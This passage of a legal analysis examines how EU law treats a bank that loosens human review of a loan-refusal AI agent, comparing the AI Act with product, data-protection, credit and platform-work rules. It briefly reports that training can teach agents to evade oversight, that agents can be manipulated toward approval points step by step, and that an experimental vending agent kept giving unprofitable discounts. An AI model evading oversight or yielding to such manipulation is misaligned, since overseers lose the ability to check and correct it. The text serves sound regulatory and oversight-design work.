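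AESIA distinguishes a "human in the loop", who intervenes in every action before it takes effect, from a "human on the loop", who supervises afterwards and can reverse what the system did by itself. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends a human in the loop, even when the volume of actions is high. It advises against supervision after the fact because the effects on people's rights may be difficult to reverse. In one of its examples, which is close to the bank's case, a system proposes an amount of financial aid for a family and an official has to validate each proposal.

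This advice counts against reviewing only 1 refusal in 20 to save officers' time. But the bank could cite another passage to defend its use of the vendor's setting. AESIA writes that "it is up to the deployer to determine the level of autonomy" for its use case, while the provider builds the technical mechanisms for each level.

The context makes that defence weak. AESIA describes the choice of autonomy as a decision in the *design* of the system, and refers to providers who design systems to the deployer's requirements. If the deployer chooses at that stage, the provider can assess the chosen level before the system goes into use. The bank, however, bought a finished agent whose instructions already require full review. If AESIA meant that a deployer could later choose any level it liked, its advice would conflict with Article 26(1). The guide is also loosely edited, and AESIA at one point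 calls it a guide on transparency, so a single sentence in it is weak evidence.

AESIA's advice on records would make loosening easier to detect. It says the deployer should document the level of autonomy it uses and the procedure that goes with it. It also says the system should record the action it proposed or carried out and the action the responsible person finally took. An authority could use these records to calculate how often officers disagreed with the agent, and would notice if reversals fell sharply after the bank shortened its reviews.

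### The draft standard on human oversight

AESIA refers its readers to prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard that was then meant to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have since moved the rules on oversight to a separate draft, prEN 18229-3. Part 1 is titled "Logging" in their *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the version they circulated for comment in May, but it may still affect what evidence of human review a system keeps.

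DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's entry for Part 3, lists a publication date of 7 August 2026 and a comment deadline of 7 October. Part 3 is therefore still a draft and gives no presumption of conformity.

According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a summary on a technology standards website, Part 3 contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for human oversight in any sector. It is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, usually providers under the Act. The summary doesn't mention settings that deployers can change. Any rules on such settings would mainly concern the vendor, for example how it limits them or explains them in the instructions.

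Such rules could still matter a lot to the bank. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that standardisation was arguably where the real rule-making would take place, because following a standard is cheaper and safer for a provider than interpreting the law alone. A demanding standard could narrow the gap they found in the proposal, since a vendor that wanted the presumption could no longer write lax instructions. If the final standard required vendors to test every review setting they offer and report the results, the bank could learn from the instructions whether the vendor had assessed reviews of 1 refusal in 20. If the standard allowed sampling without conditions, a vendor could recommend sampling and still get the presumption, and a bank that followed the recommendation would comply with Article 26(1).

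The standards are already late. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius reported that the Commission expected the first references to appear in the Official Journal in 2024 or 2025. The work also depends on related drafts, including prEN 18228 on risk management, which could affect how vendors deal with customers who predictably cut back on reviews. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* reported in February 2026 that this draft had gone to the Commission before public comment.

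CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided on an exceptional procedure to save time on AI standards. If national members approve a draft at the comment stage, the organisations can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. If Part 3 follows this route, a comment from October 2026 asking for clearer rules on adjustable settings might not affect the first edition, which vendors could be using when the high-risk duties start.

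## How product-safety and data-protection law treat similar changes

Until the Commission publishes its guidelines on substantial modification, other EU laws offer the best clues to how authorities will treat a loosened review. The AI Act took the concept of substantial modification from product law, as CERRE notes with reference to Recital 128, and product law has long dealt with customers who remove safeguards. Data-protection and consumer-credit law, by contrast, apply to the bank directly. If the bank cuts its reviews, it may remain a deployer under the AI Act and still turn its refusals into automated decisions under data-protection law.

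### The Blue Guide's three criteria

The European Commission's *Blue Guide* on EU product rules (2022) is a non-binding handbook for laws on products such as toys, lifts and machines. It treats a product that someone has changed after it went into service as a new product if three conditions are all met:

1. The change modifies the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this.
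2. The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
3. Someone makes the product available to others, or puts it into service if the relevant law covers that too.

The person who made the change then becomes the manufacturer. The guide sets out a parallel test for software updates.

If the bank removes the approval step and puts nothing in its place, all three conditions are probably met. The agent now refuses applicants by itself, more wrongful refusals get through, and the AI Act covers putting a system into service for one's own use. If officers still review every refusal in the bank's own software, the second condition is doubtful because the risk has hardly changed. The bank could then argue that a change that "affects" compliance must also increase risk to meet the AI Act's test, because the legislators were borrowing an established concept. But they left that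 condition out of Article 3(23), and a handbook can't add it to the Act.

Under the Blue Guide, a new manufacturer need not repeat tests or write new documentation for aspects that the modification doesn't affect. A bank that changes only the approval step could therefore rely on the vendor's existing documentation about training data, if the vendor hands it over, but the bank would still be responsible for the whole agent. The guide also assigns responsibility to whoever carries out changes "or has changes carried out". This supports treating the bank, rather than the software consultancy it hires, as the one that modifies the agent.

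The guide is a poor model for deployers' responsibilities. It states that end-users have no responsibilities under product law, so other rules govern what they do with a product. The AI Act departs from this tradition by giving deployers duties of their own.

### When a factory bypasses a machine guard

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, has a narrower test. A modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. That hazard or risk must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the existing safety control system, or additional measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Recital 26 summarises these as "new significant protective measures".

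Suppose a factory has a metal press with a hinged guard. A switch called an interlock stops the press whenever the guard is open. The factory could loosen this protection in several ways:

- **It tapes down the switch** so that workers can clear jams without stopping the press. The risk rises sharply, but the remedy is to remove the tape. Nobody needs to add a guard or alter the control system, so this is probably not a substantial modification. It is a breach of workplace-safety duties.
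- **It cuts a larger opening for longer pieces of metal** and adds a light curtain, a sensor that stops the press when a hand breaks the beam. Connecting the sensor means altering the safety control system, so the modification is substantial and the factory needs a new conformity assessment. If the new protection works, the factory need not be in breach of its workplace duties.
- **It cuts the larger opening and adds nothing.** The press still requires the light curtain, so the modification is substantial, and the factory also breaches its workplace duties by letting people use the press.

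Whether taping the switch is a substantial modification is arguable. A press running with its guard open could be said to require a light curtain, which would make the bypass substantial. But the factory can simply restore the missing safeguard, which is hardly a "new" protective measure. The Commission's guide to the regulation does not yet settle the point. IBF Solutions, which sells CE-marking software, reports in its online *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that a working group is looking at substantial modification, but that the four chapters published in October 2026 cover other subjects, such as vibration and cybersecurity.

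The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Under the directive it replaces, manufacturers, safety experts and national bodies had to judge for themselves which modifications required a new assessment, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*.

If the AI Act used the Machinery Regulation's test, removing the approval step might not make the bank a provider, because the remedy would be to restore the step. The AI Act's test doesn't depend on what remedy a change requires, so the Act is stricter with the bank than the Machinery Regulation is with the factory.

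Workplace law, however, prevents the factory from leaving the switch taped. The European Union's *Directive 2009/104/EC* (2009) on work equipment requires employers to keep equipment compliant with the applicable product rules "throughout its working life". Competent people must inspect equipment exposed to deterioration after events that could make it unsafe, such as modification work, and the employer must record the results. Guards must not be easy to remove or disable. EU law also forbids workers to disconnect or remove safety devices arbitrarily.

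The AI Act has no equivalent of the employer's duty to keep equipment compliant. A factory must meet the requirements for a machine guard even if the manual barely mentions the guard, whereas the requirements of Article 14 apply to the bank mainly through the vendor's instructions. The Act also does not require a competent person to inspect the agent after the bank reorganises its reviews. The closest requirement is that the bank update its fundamental rights impact assessment.

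The Machinery Regulation is also more specific about settings, requiring manufacturers to prevent operators from changing them where this could lead to a hazardous situation. For tasks that can only be done with a guard open, such as adjusting a tool, the manufacturer may offer a special mode. That mode must lock out all other modes, let dangerous parts move only while the operator holds down a control, limit the risk of each movement, and prevent the machine's sensors from setting off dangerous movements. If the manufacturer can't meet all these conditions at once, it must provide other protection that keeps the work area safe.

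A vendor could design a setting for reviewing 1 refusal in 20 along the same lines. With sampling on, the agent might be allowed to refuse only applications for small loans and hold the rest for an officer. The AI Act does not require this, but it would help the vendor show that its oversight measures are commensurate with the risks.

### Medical software and the maker's intended purpose

Under Article 16 of the Medical Device Regulation, a person takes on the manufacturer's obligations by either changing the intended purpose of a device already on the market or modifying the device in a way that may affect its compliance. The AI Act's 2021 proposal had a similar rule under which a change of purpose alone was enough, but the legislators later dropped it for systems that were already high-risk.

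The Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together national authorities, has published guidance on which software changes are significant. Manufacturers use it only to work out whether a device certified under the old rules can stay on the market during the transition to the new ones. CERRE recommends the guidance's format, a decision flowchart with examples of significant and non-significant changes, as a model for guidance on the AI Act.

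One question in that flowchart is whether a closed-loop algorithm, which acts on its own output, replaces input that the user previously had to give. This is close to the bank's situation. Suppose a hospital pump suggests a dose and a nurse has to confirm it. An update that lets the pump deliver the dose without confirmation is a significant change. By the same logic, so is an update that lets the agent send refusals without an officer. The flowchart doesn't apply if the nurse merely confirms faster than before, because the software hasn't changed.

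The EU Court of Justice has ruled twice on how a manufacturer's intended purpose affects whether a product is a medical device. In *Brain Products* (C-219/11, 2012), a company tried to stop a competitor from selling a system for recording the brain's electrical activity because it wasn't certified as a medical device. The competitor replied that it did not intend the system for medical use. The Court held that a product for investigating a physiological process is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The possibility that a doctor might use it for diagnosis was not enough.

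*Snitem* (C-329/16, 2017) concerned software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. It compared a patient's data with the drugs a doctor was considering, and warned of contraindications, interactions and excessive doses. The Court held that software is a medical device with respect to such a function, even though it does not act on the body itself. The doctor still wrote the prescription, but that did not change the classification.

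Together, the rulings suggest that the maker sets the purpose but can't use its description to exclude a purpose that a function plainly has. The AI Act's definition of intended purpose also starts from the provider's intention. But if the vendor supplies a function for refusing applicants automatically, a court may consider that function as well as the brochure's description of the agent as an assistant. Neither ruling concerned a customer who removed a safeguard, so they help establish the original purpose but don't settle when a later user has modified it.

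### Software updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets cybersecurity requirements for digital products, and its definition of substantial modification is the closest to the AI Act's. A change after the sale is substantial if it affects whether the product meets the law's essential cybersecurity requirements, or if it alters the intended purpose that the original assessment covered.

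Under the recitals of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (2024), a security update that only reduces risk is usually not a substantial modification, and neither is a new language or set of icons. A new feature that alters the product's original functions or performance is substantial if it also meets the law's other criteria. According to CERRE, the Commission's draft guidance added factors for judging individual cases, such as whether an update opens new routes for attack or makes a known risk more likely or more harmful.

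The European Commission published the final guidance on 27 July 2026. It is non-binding, covers substantial modification and contains 67 practical examples, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The Cyber Resilience Act's main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's duties start to apply to systems like the bank's agent.

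Under the Cyber Resilience Act, switching off a password check would probably be a substantial modification, because it makes an attack easier. Removing the loan officers' approval step would not be, unless that step also protects the agent against tampering. Even then, the bank would not become the manufacturer by changing its own copy, because Article 22 applies only to someone who also makes the modified product available on the market.

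The laws use the same term for tests that differ on the points that matter most to a deployer:

| Law or guidance | Must the risk increase? | Is a new purpose enough without a change to the product? | Can a business become the maker by modifying a product for its own use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Guide | Yes | Unclear | Only where the relevant law covers putting into service |
| Machinery Regulation | Yes, and it must require certain protective measures | No | Yes |
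| Medical Device Regulation | No | Yes | Yes, on its wording |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Not expressly | No | No |
| AI Act, for systems already high-risk | Not expressly | No | Yes |

An argument that works under one of these laws can therefore fail under another. If a bank cited the Cyber Resilience Act guidance to show that a small software change is harmless, it would still have to deal with the AI Act's rule that a deployer can become the provider without selling anything.

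### When a refusal counts as solely automated

Product law offers little guidance on change A, in which officers review every refusal in 54 seconds, because the product stays the same. Data-protection law regulates how the bank reaches each decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation gives the refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court of Justice interprets this right as a prohibition, so it protects applicants even if they don't object.

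There are three exceptions. A solely automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

The Court applied the article to credit scoring in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023). A lender had refused an applicant a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The agency argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. Otherwise the agency would not owe applicants an explanation of an automated decision, and the lender could not explain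 the score because it would not know how the agency had calculated it.

A decision can therefore fall under Article 22 even when a person is involved at the end of the process. European data-protection authorities had reached a similar view in joint guidelines in 2018. They wrote that human involvement must be meaningful and not a token gesture. They added that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

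Change D, in which no officer reviews any refusal, is the simple case under the GDPR. Every refusal becomes a solely automated decision from the first day, whether the bank removes the approval step or has a script release the cases. The result should be the same if a clerk releases them unread, because the clerk decides nothing. Whether a clerk or a script releases the cases hardly matters under the GDPR, but it may affect the bank's status under the AI Act.

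With change A, the bank can show that an officer opened each file. But a fall in reversals from 400 a month to 80 would suggest that the officers have time only to check the name and click. If so, the agent in effect decides, and thinning has turned a reviewed decision into an automated one.

It would stretch *SCHUFA* to conclude that the bank already draws strongly on the agent because 96% of the agent's proposed refusals stand, even with three-minute reviews. A high rate of agreement may just mean that the agent is usually right, and the gap that worried the Court doesn't exist when one bank both runs the agent and makes the decision. The better test is whether the officer really assesses the case. Still, a bank that wants to rely on its officers should be able to show that they sometimes disagree with the agent, and why.

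Under Change B, the 500 applicants whose files an officer reads receive a human decision, and the other 9,500 receive a solely automated one. The bank can't use the reviewed sample to defend the automated decisions, because Article 22 protects each person individually.

If Article 22 applies, the bank will probably rely on the contract exception, which requires the automated decision to be necessary for the contract. This will be hard to show, because data-protection authorities interpret "necessary" narrowly and the bank has until now reviewed every refusal by hand. Saving about 500 hours a month makes automation convenient but does not by itself make it necessary. The bank could ask for explicit consent instead, but it would have to keep some officers to provide a real alternative for applicants who do not consent.

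The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a separate Digital Omnibus that would amend it, but that proposal does not appear to have become law. Under the proposed wording, the contract exception could apply even if a human could have made the decision. This would remove the main GDPR objection to change D, though the bank would still have to provide human intervention when applicants request it. The bank would also still have to follow the vendor's instructions, as the AI Act requires.

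Article 22 also makes up for a weakness in Article 26 of the AI Act. Lax vendor instructions don't help the bank under Article 22, because they are irrelevant to whether a decision is solely automated. The GDPR has applied since 2018, so an applicant could bring a complaint about changes A, B or D today.

### Duties on lenders and platforms

The new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, gives borrowers a right to human intervention at a lower threshold. The right applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, even if an officer has read the file. Under Article 18, the consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, express a view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses an application must tell the consumer about the automated processing and the right to a human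 assessment. Member states had to apply their national rules implementing the directive from 20 November 2026. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages.

This right doesn't replace the review that the vendor's instructions require, in which the officer checks every refusal before it takes effect. The directive provides a review only afterwards, and only for applicants who ask. Suppose the bank adopts change D, so that about 400 people a month receive a refusal that an officer would have reversed. If one in four of them asks for a review and the officers correct every error, 100 get their loans and 300 do not. The bank would also save less than it hopes, because it would have to keep enough competent officers to handle the requests.

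The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, regulates companies such as delivery platforms that manage workers through automated systems. Its oversight rules are much closer to what critics of Article 26 wanted:

- The platform must provide sufficient human resources to oversee individual decisions and evaluate their effects. It has to carry out an evaluation at least every two years.
- Overseers need the competence, training and authority for the job, including to override automated decisions.
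- The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise overseers for doing that job.
- A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Since a directive can't by itself impose duties on a private company, couriers in a country that missed the deadline may have to wait for the national rules. Borrowers face the same limit under the Consumer Credit Directive.

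These rules cover several situations that the AI Act leaves uncertain. A platform that cut its reviewers' time to 54 seconds per case would have to explain how its human resources were still sufficient. One that reduced the bonuses of reviewers who overrode the system too often would break the rule against penalising them. The bank's officers have no such explicit protection, although the leaked draft of the AI Act from January 2021 contained something similar. A platform could not adopt change D for account suspensions, even if the vendor's instructions allowed it.

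The comparison also weakens any argument that "support" in Article 26(2) of the AI Act obviously includes enough staff, because the EU adopted both laws in 2024 but put "sufficient human resources" only in the other.

### A guard and a reviewer

The approval step in the bank's software is quite like the interlock on the press. The manufacturer designed both as part of the product, customers have a predictable reason to bypass them, and someone can check whether they still work. Product law is therefore a good guide for changes to the approval step, and it supports keeping the user's breach of duty separate from the question of who has become the manufacturer.

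A loan officer protects an applicant only by reading the file and being willing to disagree with the agent, whereas a machine guard keeps a hand out of the press whatever the worker is thinking about. Two officers with the same training may perform differently, and the same officer may do worse late in the afternoon. A duty to keep equipment compliant through maintenance makes sense for a hinge or a switch. The equivalent for an officer would be a reasonable workload and a manager who accepts reversals, and a conformity assessment before the sale can't establish either.

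The people at risk are also less able to notice the change at the bank. The worker at the press can see that the guard is open and refuse to go near it. A rejected applicant can't see whether an officer spent three minutes on the file or none, and may assume that the decision was correct. An inspector walking through the factory could spot the tape on the switch, but at the bank under change A would only see officers at their desks approving cases.

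## How the rules apply to AI agents with adjustable autonomy

A deployer can set human review of an AI agent at many levels between full review and none, unlike a machine guard, which is either open or closed. The bank has so far used one autonomy setting, for reviewing refusals. An agent that handles a whole loan application could have a separate setting for each task, such as fetching credit records, asking for documents, closing files and refusing loans.

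The AI Act has no special rules for adjustable autonomy. Digitalisierung & Recht's *KI-Agenten und KI-Verordnung*, a German legal blog post from November 2026, notes that the Act has no separate concept of an AI agent. An agent is an AI system like any other, so a high-risk agent with adjustable autonomy has to meet the same Article 14 requirements as one without it.

### What a deployer can set

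Settings for a particular action come in roughly four grades:

- An officer approves the action every time.
- An officer approves it only in listed cases, such as refusals of loans above €10,000.
- The agent acts alone, and an officer checks a sample.
- The agent acts alone, and nobody checks.

Some products decide case by case whether to ask a person for approval. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes one from Kyvvu, a company to which Kaptein and Khan belong. It works with agents built in LangChain, LangGraph and Microsoft Copilot Studio. Before each step, the agent submits its proposed action to software that runs outside the agent. The software checks the action against the organisation's policies, taking into account what the agent has already done, then allows, pauses or blocks it. During a pause, the software can ask a person for approval.

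Each policy gives the action a score π between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the action would violate that policy. The software combines the scores into a total, v:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × … × (1 − πₙ)

Suppose three policies give a proposed refusal scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The combined score is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.5. If the bank has set the threshold for asking an officer at 0.4, the software holds the refusal back, although no single policy scored it above 0.3. If the bank raises the threshold to 0.6, the software issues the refusal without asking an officer, so the bank has loosened oversight by changing one number. The threshold is also hard to interpret, because Kaptein and colleagues concede that the current scores indicate severity and that nobody has calibrated them against actual violations.

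### Whether Article 14 allows an off switch

Article 14(1) requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. This covers the whole period of use, so a vendor does not meet the requirement if one click makes effective oversight impossible, even though people can oversee the agent whenever they leave oversight switched on. Article 14(2) also extends the requirement to risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a vendor can easily foresee that a bank will switch off reviews that take up 500 hours a month.

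Whether the switch complies with the Act depends on what it turns off. Without an approval step, the agent no longer waits for a person, but a person can still intervene if they keep the powers in Article 14(4), such as overriding an output or halting the system. An agent can therefore go without approval for some actions and still comply, as long as officers can follow what it does, reverse its decisions and stop it. A setting that also disabled those powers would be very unlikely to comply.

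Nannini, Smith and colleagues read Article 14 similarly in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). They find no general duty to have a person approve an action in advance, apart from the two-person rule for biometric identification. Relying on the words "appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14(4), they argue that whether prior approval is needed depends on the provider's risk analysis. If the remaining risk is acceptable without prior approval, a later check can be enough. If an action's irreversibility makes the remaining risk unacceptable, somebody must be able to intervene before or during it. Their examples of irreversible actions include sending emails to third parties and making payments.

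Nannini and colleagues would also set the level of oversight for each action. An action would start with a risk level based on its type, and live data, such as the model's confidence, would raise or lower it. A credit score close to the cut-off would get more human attention than one far below it, because the agent is more likely to be wrong near the cut-off. This is a sensible way to design a credit agent, but they go too far in describing it as something Article 14 already requires. Article 14(3) requires measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and doesn't mention individual actions. They also say that no existing infrastructure could meet such a requirement.

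### Why approving everything is not the safe choice

A cautious vendor might fix every setting at "ask every time". Suppose the agent takes 40 steps to process an application that ends in a proposed refusal. For 10,000 refusals a month, officers would have to approve 400,000 steps. At 15 seconds each, the approvals would take nearly 1,700 hours, more than three times what the bank spends now. Officers would also see fragments of a file instead of the whole.

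Kaptein and colleagues argue that sending every action to a person for approval satisfies the letter of Article 14 "while defeating its purpose". A reviewer with too much context to read and little time may approve requests without checking them. The violation may also lie in the sequence of actions. Reading a customer database and sending an email are each harmless, but an agent that does one after the other may be leaking data. Someone can also manipulate an agent into reaching the approval point through steps that each look innocent. It is doubtful that sending every action to a person satisfies even the letter of Article 14, which requires *effective* oversight.

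Gardhouse and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that Article 14(4) assumes people can understand a system's behaviour in real time and can halt or reverse its actions, and that agents may not allow either. An automatic kill switch works only if somebody has anticipated the events that should trigger it. Rolling an agent back requires a safe earlier state, which may not exist after it has sent a message or moved money. They also point out that close oversight is expensive and undermines the main reason for buying an agent.

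In a 2025 experiment, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The agent lost money by repeatedly selling goods below cost and giving discounts to employees who asked for them. An overseer approving one sale at a time might have let most of them through, because the problem was the pattern. Results improved when Anthropic repeated the test in its offices with newer models and better oversight tools, but a harmful pattern is still hard to spot when reviewing one action at a time.

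The bank's agent is an easier case than most because its most important output is a single refusal per applicant, which an officer can read and the bank can later reverse. Reversal still comes too late for someone who has lost a flat in the meantime. The objection from Gardhouse and colleagues is stronger against an agent that negotiates with applicants, moves money and updates records in hundreds of small steps.

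### Oversight set in advance

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, agree that approving each action defeats the point of an agent, and add that checking only overall patterns catches harm too late. They propose moving part of the oversight to before the agent acts. A person writes an agenda that sets out rules, constraints and values, and the conditions under which the agent must hand a case over. The agent works within this agenda, and afterwards the person inspects what it did and revises the agenda.

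For the bank, an agenda might require the agent not to count parental leave as a gap in employment, to pass every case near the cut-off to an officer, and to stop if refusals rise by a quarter within a week. Officers still intervene, but at points chosen in advance.

Baum and colleagues set three conditions for this to work. People must be able to state the agenda as reasons, check the agent's conduct against it, and revise it in a way that changes what the agent does. They match these conditions to the abilities in Article 14(4) to understand, interpret, override and halt a system. They don't match any of the conditions to point (b), on awareness of automation bias, which is an awkward omission because someone who reads tidy logs every week may come to trust them too much. They do warn that agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control.

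The account by Baum and colleagues is also limited to one person supervising an agent, and they say that applying it to an institution would take further work. At the bank, the manager who writes the agenda, the officer who handles the escalated cases and the analyst who reads the logs may be three people with different incentives. Baum and colleagues also suspect that today's agents don't meet their conditions in any demanding sense. They advise postponing the use of high-risk agents if these agents need this kind of oversight and can't yet support it.

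### What a conformity assessment would have to cover

A vendor can offer settings that require less human approval, but it has to show that the remaining oversight is enough in each one. Whether it has done so for a setting also determines whether a deployer's later switch to that setting counts as foreseen.

An agent with six adjustable actions and four grades for each has 4⁶, or 4,096, possible configurations, not counting the choice of sampling rate. No vendor will test them all. The obvious shortcut is to assess the configuration with the least oversight and assume that all stricter ones comply too.

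The shortcut fails in two situations. First, requiring more approvals can make each one worse, as the example of 400,000 approvals shows. Second, settings can interact. Suppose the bank lets the agent request missing documents without approval, and also lets it close a file when the documents don't arrive. An officer who checks either step can notice that the agent has asked a self-employed applicant for an employer's letter. If nobody checks, the agent closes the file and the case never reaches the officer who reviews refusals, even if that officer reviews every refusal as instructed.

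A workable assessment would therefore look something like this:

1. The vendor lists the agent's actions, the systems they reach and the people they affect.
2. It estimates how many errors remain for each action without review, and whether some groups of applicants suffer more of them.
3. It finds the actions that rely on the same human check, and tests their settings together.
4. It attaches conditions to the looser settings and, where it can, has the software enforce them.
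5. It describes the permitted range in the instructions for use, and has the agent log every change of setting.

Suppose the vendor finds that most errors occur close to the cut-off score. Of the 400 refusals that officers reverse each month, 360 are among the 3,000 cases nearest the cut-off, and 40 are among the other 7,000. The vendor could permit a setting in which officers review all of the 3,000 cases nearest the cut-off and a random 5% of the rest.

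| Setting | Refusals reviewed per month | Officers' time | Wrongful refusals that go out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every refusal | 10,000 | 500 hours | 0 |
| All near cases, 5% of the rest | 3,350 | about 168 hours | about 38 |
| A random 1 in 20 | 500 | 25 hours | about 380 |

The table assumes that officers catch every error they see, which is optimistic. The vendor would still have to justify the 38 wrongful refusals, and the 6,650 refusals that nobody reads would still be automated decisions under data-protection law. But the vendor could defend the targeted setting with evidence that also counts against reviewing a random 1 in 20.

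The assessment also has to remain meaningful after the sale. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and policies, and comparing its behaviour with what the vendor originally assessed. Without such records, nobody can tell ordinary variation from a real change. They conclude that a high-risk agent can't meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced. For agents like the bank's, this will be the legal position only from December 2027, though they describe it as current.

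Some changes come from outside the agent. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery, and two others use the rating to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds. If the first vendor recalibrates its ratings, the other two systems may receive inputs outside the range their vendors tested, even though those systems haven't changed. Similarly, a new version of a separate fraud-scoring tool could change which errors the bank's sampled review misses.

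### Locked settings, documented ranges and open switches

A vendor with locked settings has the simplest assessment, because it has only one arrangement to cover. If the bank wants fewer reviews, it has to ask the vendor or tamper with the product. But the bank can't adjust the settings itself if its applicants or loans differ from those the vendor had in mind, and a bank that finds the lock too restrictive may write a script to bypass it.

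A **documented range** requires more work from the vendor before the sale but gives the bank some freedom, as in the targeted review above. The vendor, the bank and an authority can all tell from the instructions whether a given setting is permitted.

An **unrestricted switch** lets the bank turn off human approval for any action. The vendor can have foreseen every setting only if it assessed the agent with no approval at all. It would then have to defend about 400 wrongful loan refusals a month. If it could defend them, the approval step was probably unnecessary; otherwise, it shouldn't have supplied the switch. It is hard to see how a vendor could justify such a switch for an action as consequential as refusing a loan.

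Some vendors may still supply the switch and write in the instructions that nobody should use it for refusals. They could cite Article 14(3), which allows them to leave some measures to the deployer. But Article 9(5) requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and disabling one menu option takes little effort.

### When the bank stays within the documented range

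If the instructions permit the targeted review, the bank can adopt it and remain a deployer. The bank also complies with Article 26(1), because it is using the agent as instructed.

Any conditions the vendor attaches to a setting are part of the permission to use it. Suppose the vendor requires a return to full review if officers reverse more than 2% of the randomly sampled refusals. In a normal month they reverse about 2 out of 350. If they reverse 20 one month and the bank continues with reduced review, it breaches Article 26(1). It probably doesn't become the provider, because it hasn't changed the agent since adopting a setting that the vendor planned for. The vendor could have avoided the problem by making the software return to full review automatically.

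Nannini and colleagues suggest that deployers should be able to adjust an agent's limits "based on their risk tolerance and domain requirements". A deployer's risk tolerance is a poor guide when other people bear the risk. When the bank wrongly refuses a loan, it loses the profit on that loan, but the applicant may lose a home. The vendor should therefore base the range of allowed settings on the risk to applicants, and the bank can then choose within that range to suit its own needs.

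The kind of agenda Baum and colleagues propose is harder to classify. The bank writes it in ordinary language, so it is in effect a setting with unlimited possible values, and no vendor can assess them all. Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing an agenda could make a deployer the provider under Article 25.

Whether an instruction to the agent changes the deployer's position under the Act probably depends on the limits that the vendor assessed and that no instruction can override. An instruction to send every case involving a recent divorce to an officer only adds human review, so it will rarely take the agent outside those limits. An instruction to judge applicants under 25 more strictly changes how the agent assesses people, which the vendor is unlikely to have covered. Kaptein and colleagues warn that even extra restrictions can push an agent onto paths that nobody anticipated.

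### When tools, prompts or code take the agent outside the range

The bank can also loosen oversight without changing an autonomy setting. Suppose its engineers give the agent a web search tool to look up applicants' employers. Officers still spend three minutes reviewing each refusal, but the agent now relies partly on web pages that don't appear in the file. The officers have the same time and authority as before, but they understand less of what they are approving.

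Nannini and colleagues distinguish between an agent that picks a tool from the vendor's documented list, which is normal operation, and one that combines tools to act beyond its documented uses. According to CERRE, adding functions for using external tools and operating more autonomously is one change that can affect compliance. The vendor didn't assess the addition of the web search tool, which affects both accuracy and oversight. The bank has therefore probably made a substantial modification and become the provider, even though every approval still takes place.

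Prompts range from "write politely" to "treat every score below 500 as final". How much damage a prompt can do depends on where the vendor has put the safeguard. Nannini and colleagues stress that a prompt is not a security control, because the model may not follow it. They add that training can teach an agent to evade oversight even when its prompt forbids this. If only a sentence in the prompt stops the bank's agent from refusing applicants without asking first, the agent may not follow it and the bank can delete it. A better design is for the software that sends refusals to accept only cases an officer has released, so that no prompt can bypass the check.

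With the weaker design, deleting the sentence has the same effect as removing the approval step by changing the code, and an authority should treat it the same way. The bank shouldn't avoid a provider's duties just because the vendor wrote its safeguard in English rather than in code. The authority could also reasonably ask whether such a fragile safeguard ever met Article 14.

An agent can leave its assessed range on its own, for example if it remembers past cases and gradually changes how it handles new ones. The bank doesn't become the provider in that case, because it didn't make the change. Its defence would be much weaker if the bank had switched on a memory function that the vendor had told customers to leave off.

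### Using a general-purpose agent for a high-risk task

Suppose a small lender has a general-purpose office agent that reads email, fills in spreadsheets and searches the web. Instead of buying a credit agent, the lender tells this one to assess loan applicants. No vendor has evaluated it for that task or written instructions on how to oversee it.

The lender's role depends first on how the vendor presented the product. If a vendor markets a system as broadly useful without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the European Commission's draft guidelines treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, in particular where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. If the office agent was marketed this way, it would have been high-risk from the start. The vendor would have all the duties of a provider, and the lender would be a deployer. As with the bank's credit agent, Article 25(1)(c)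 would not apply.

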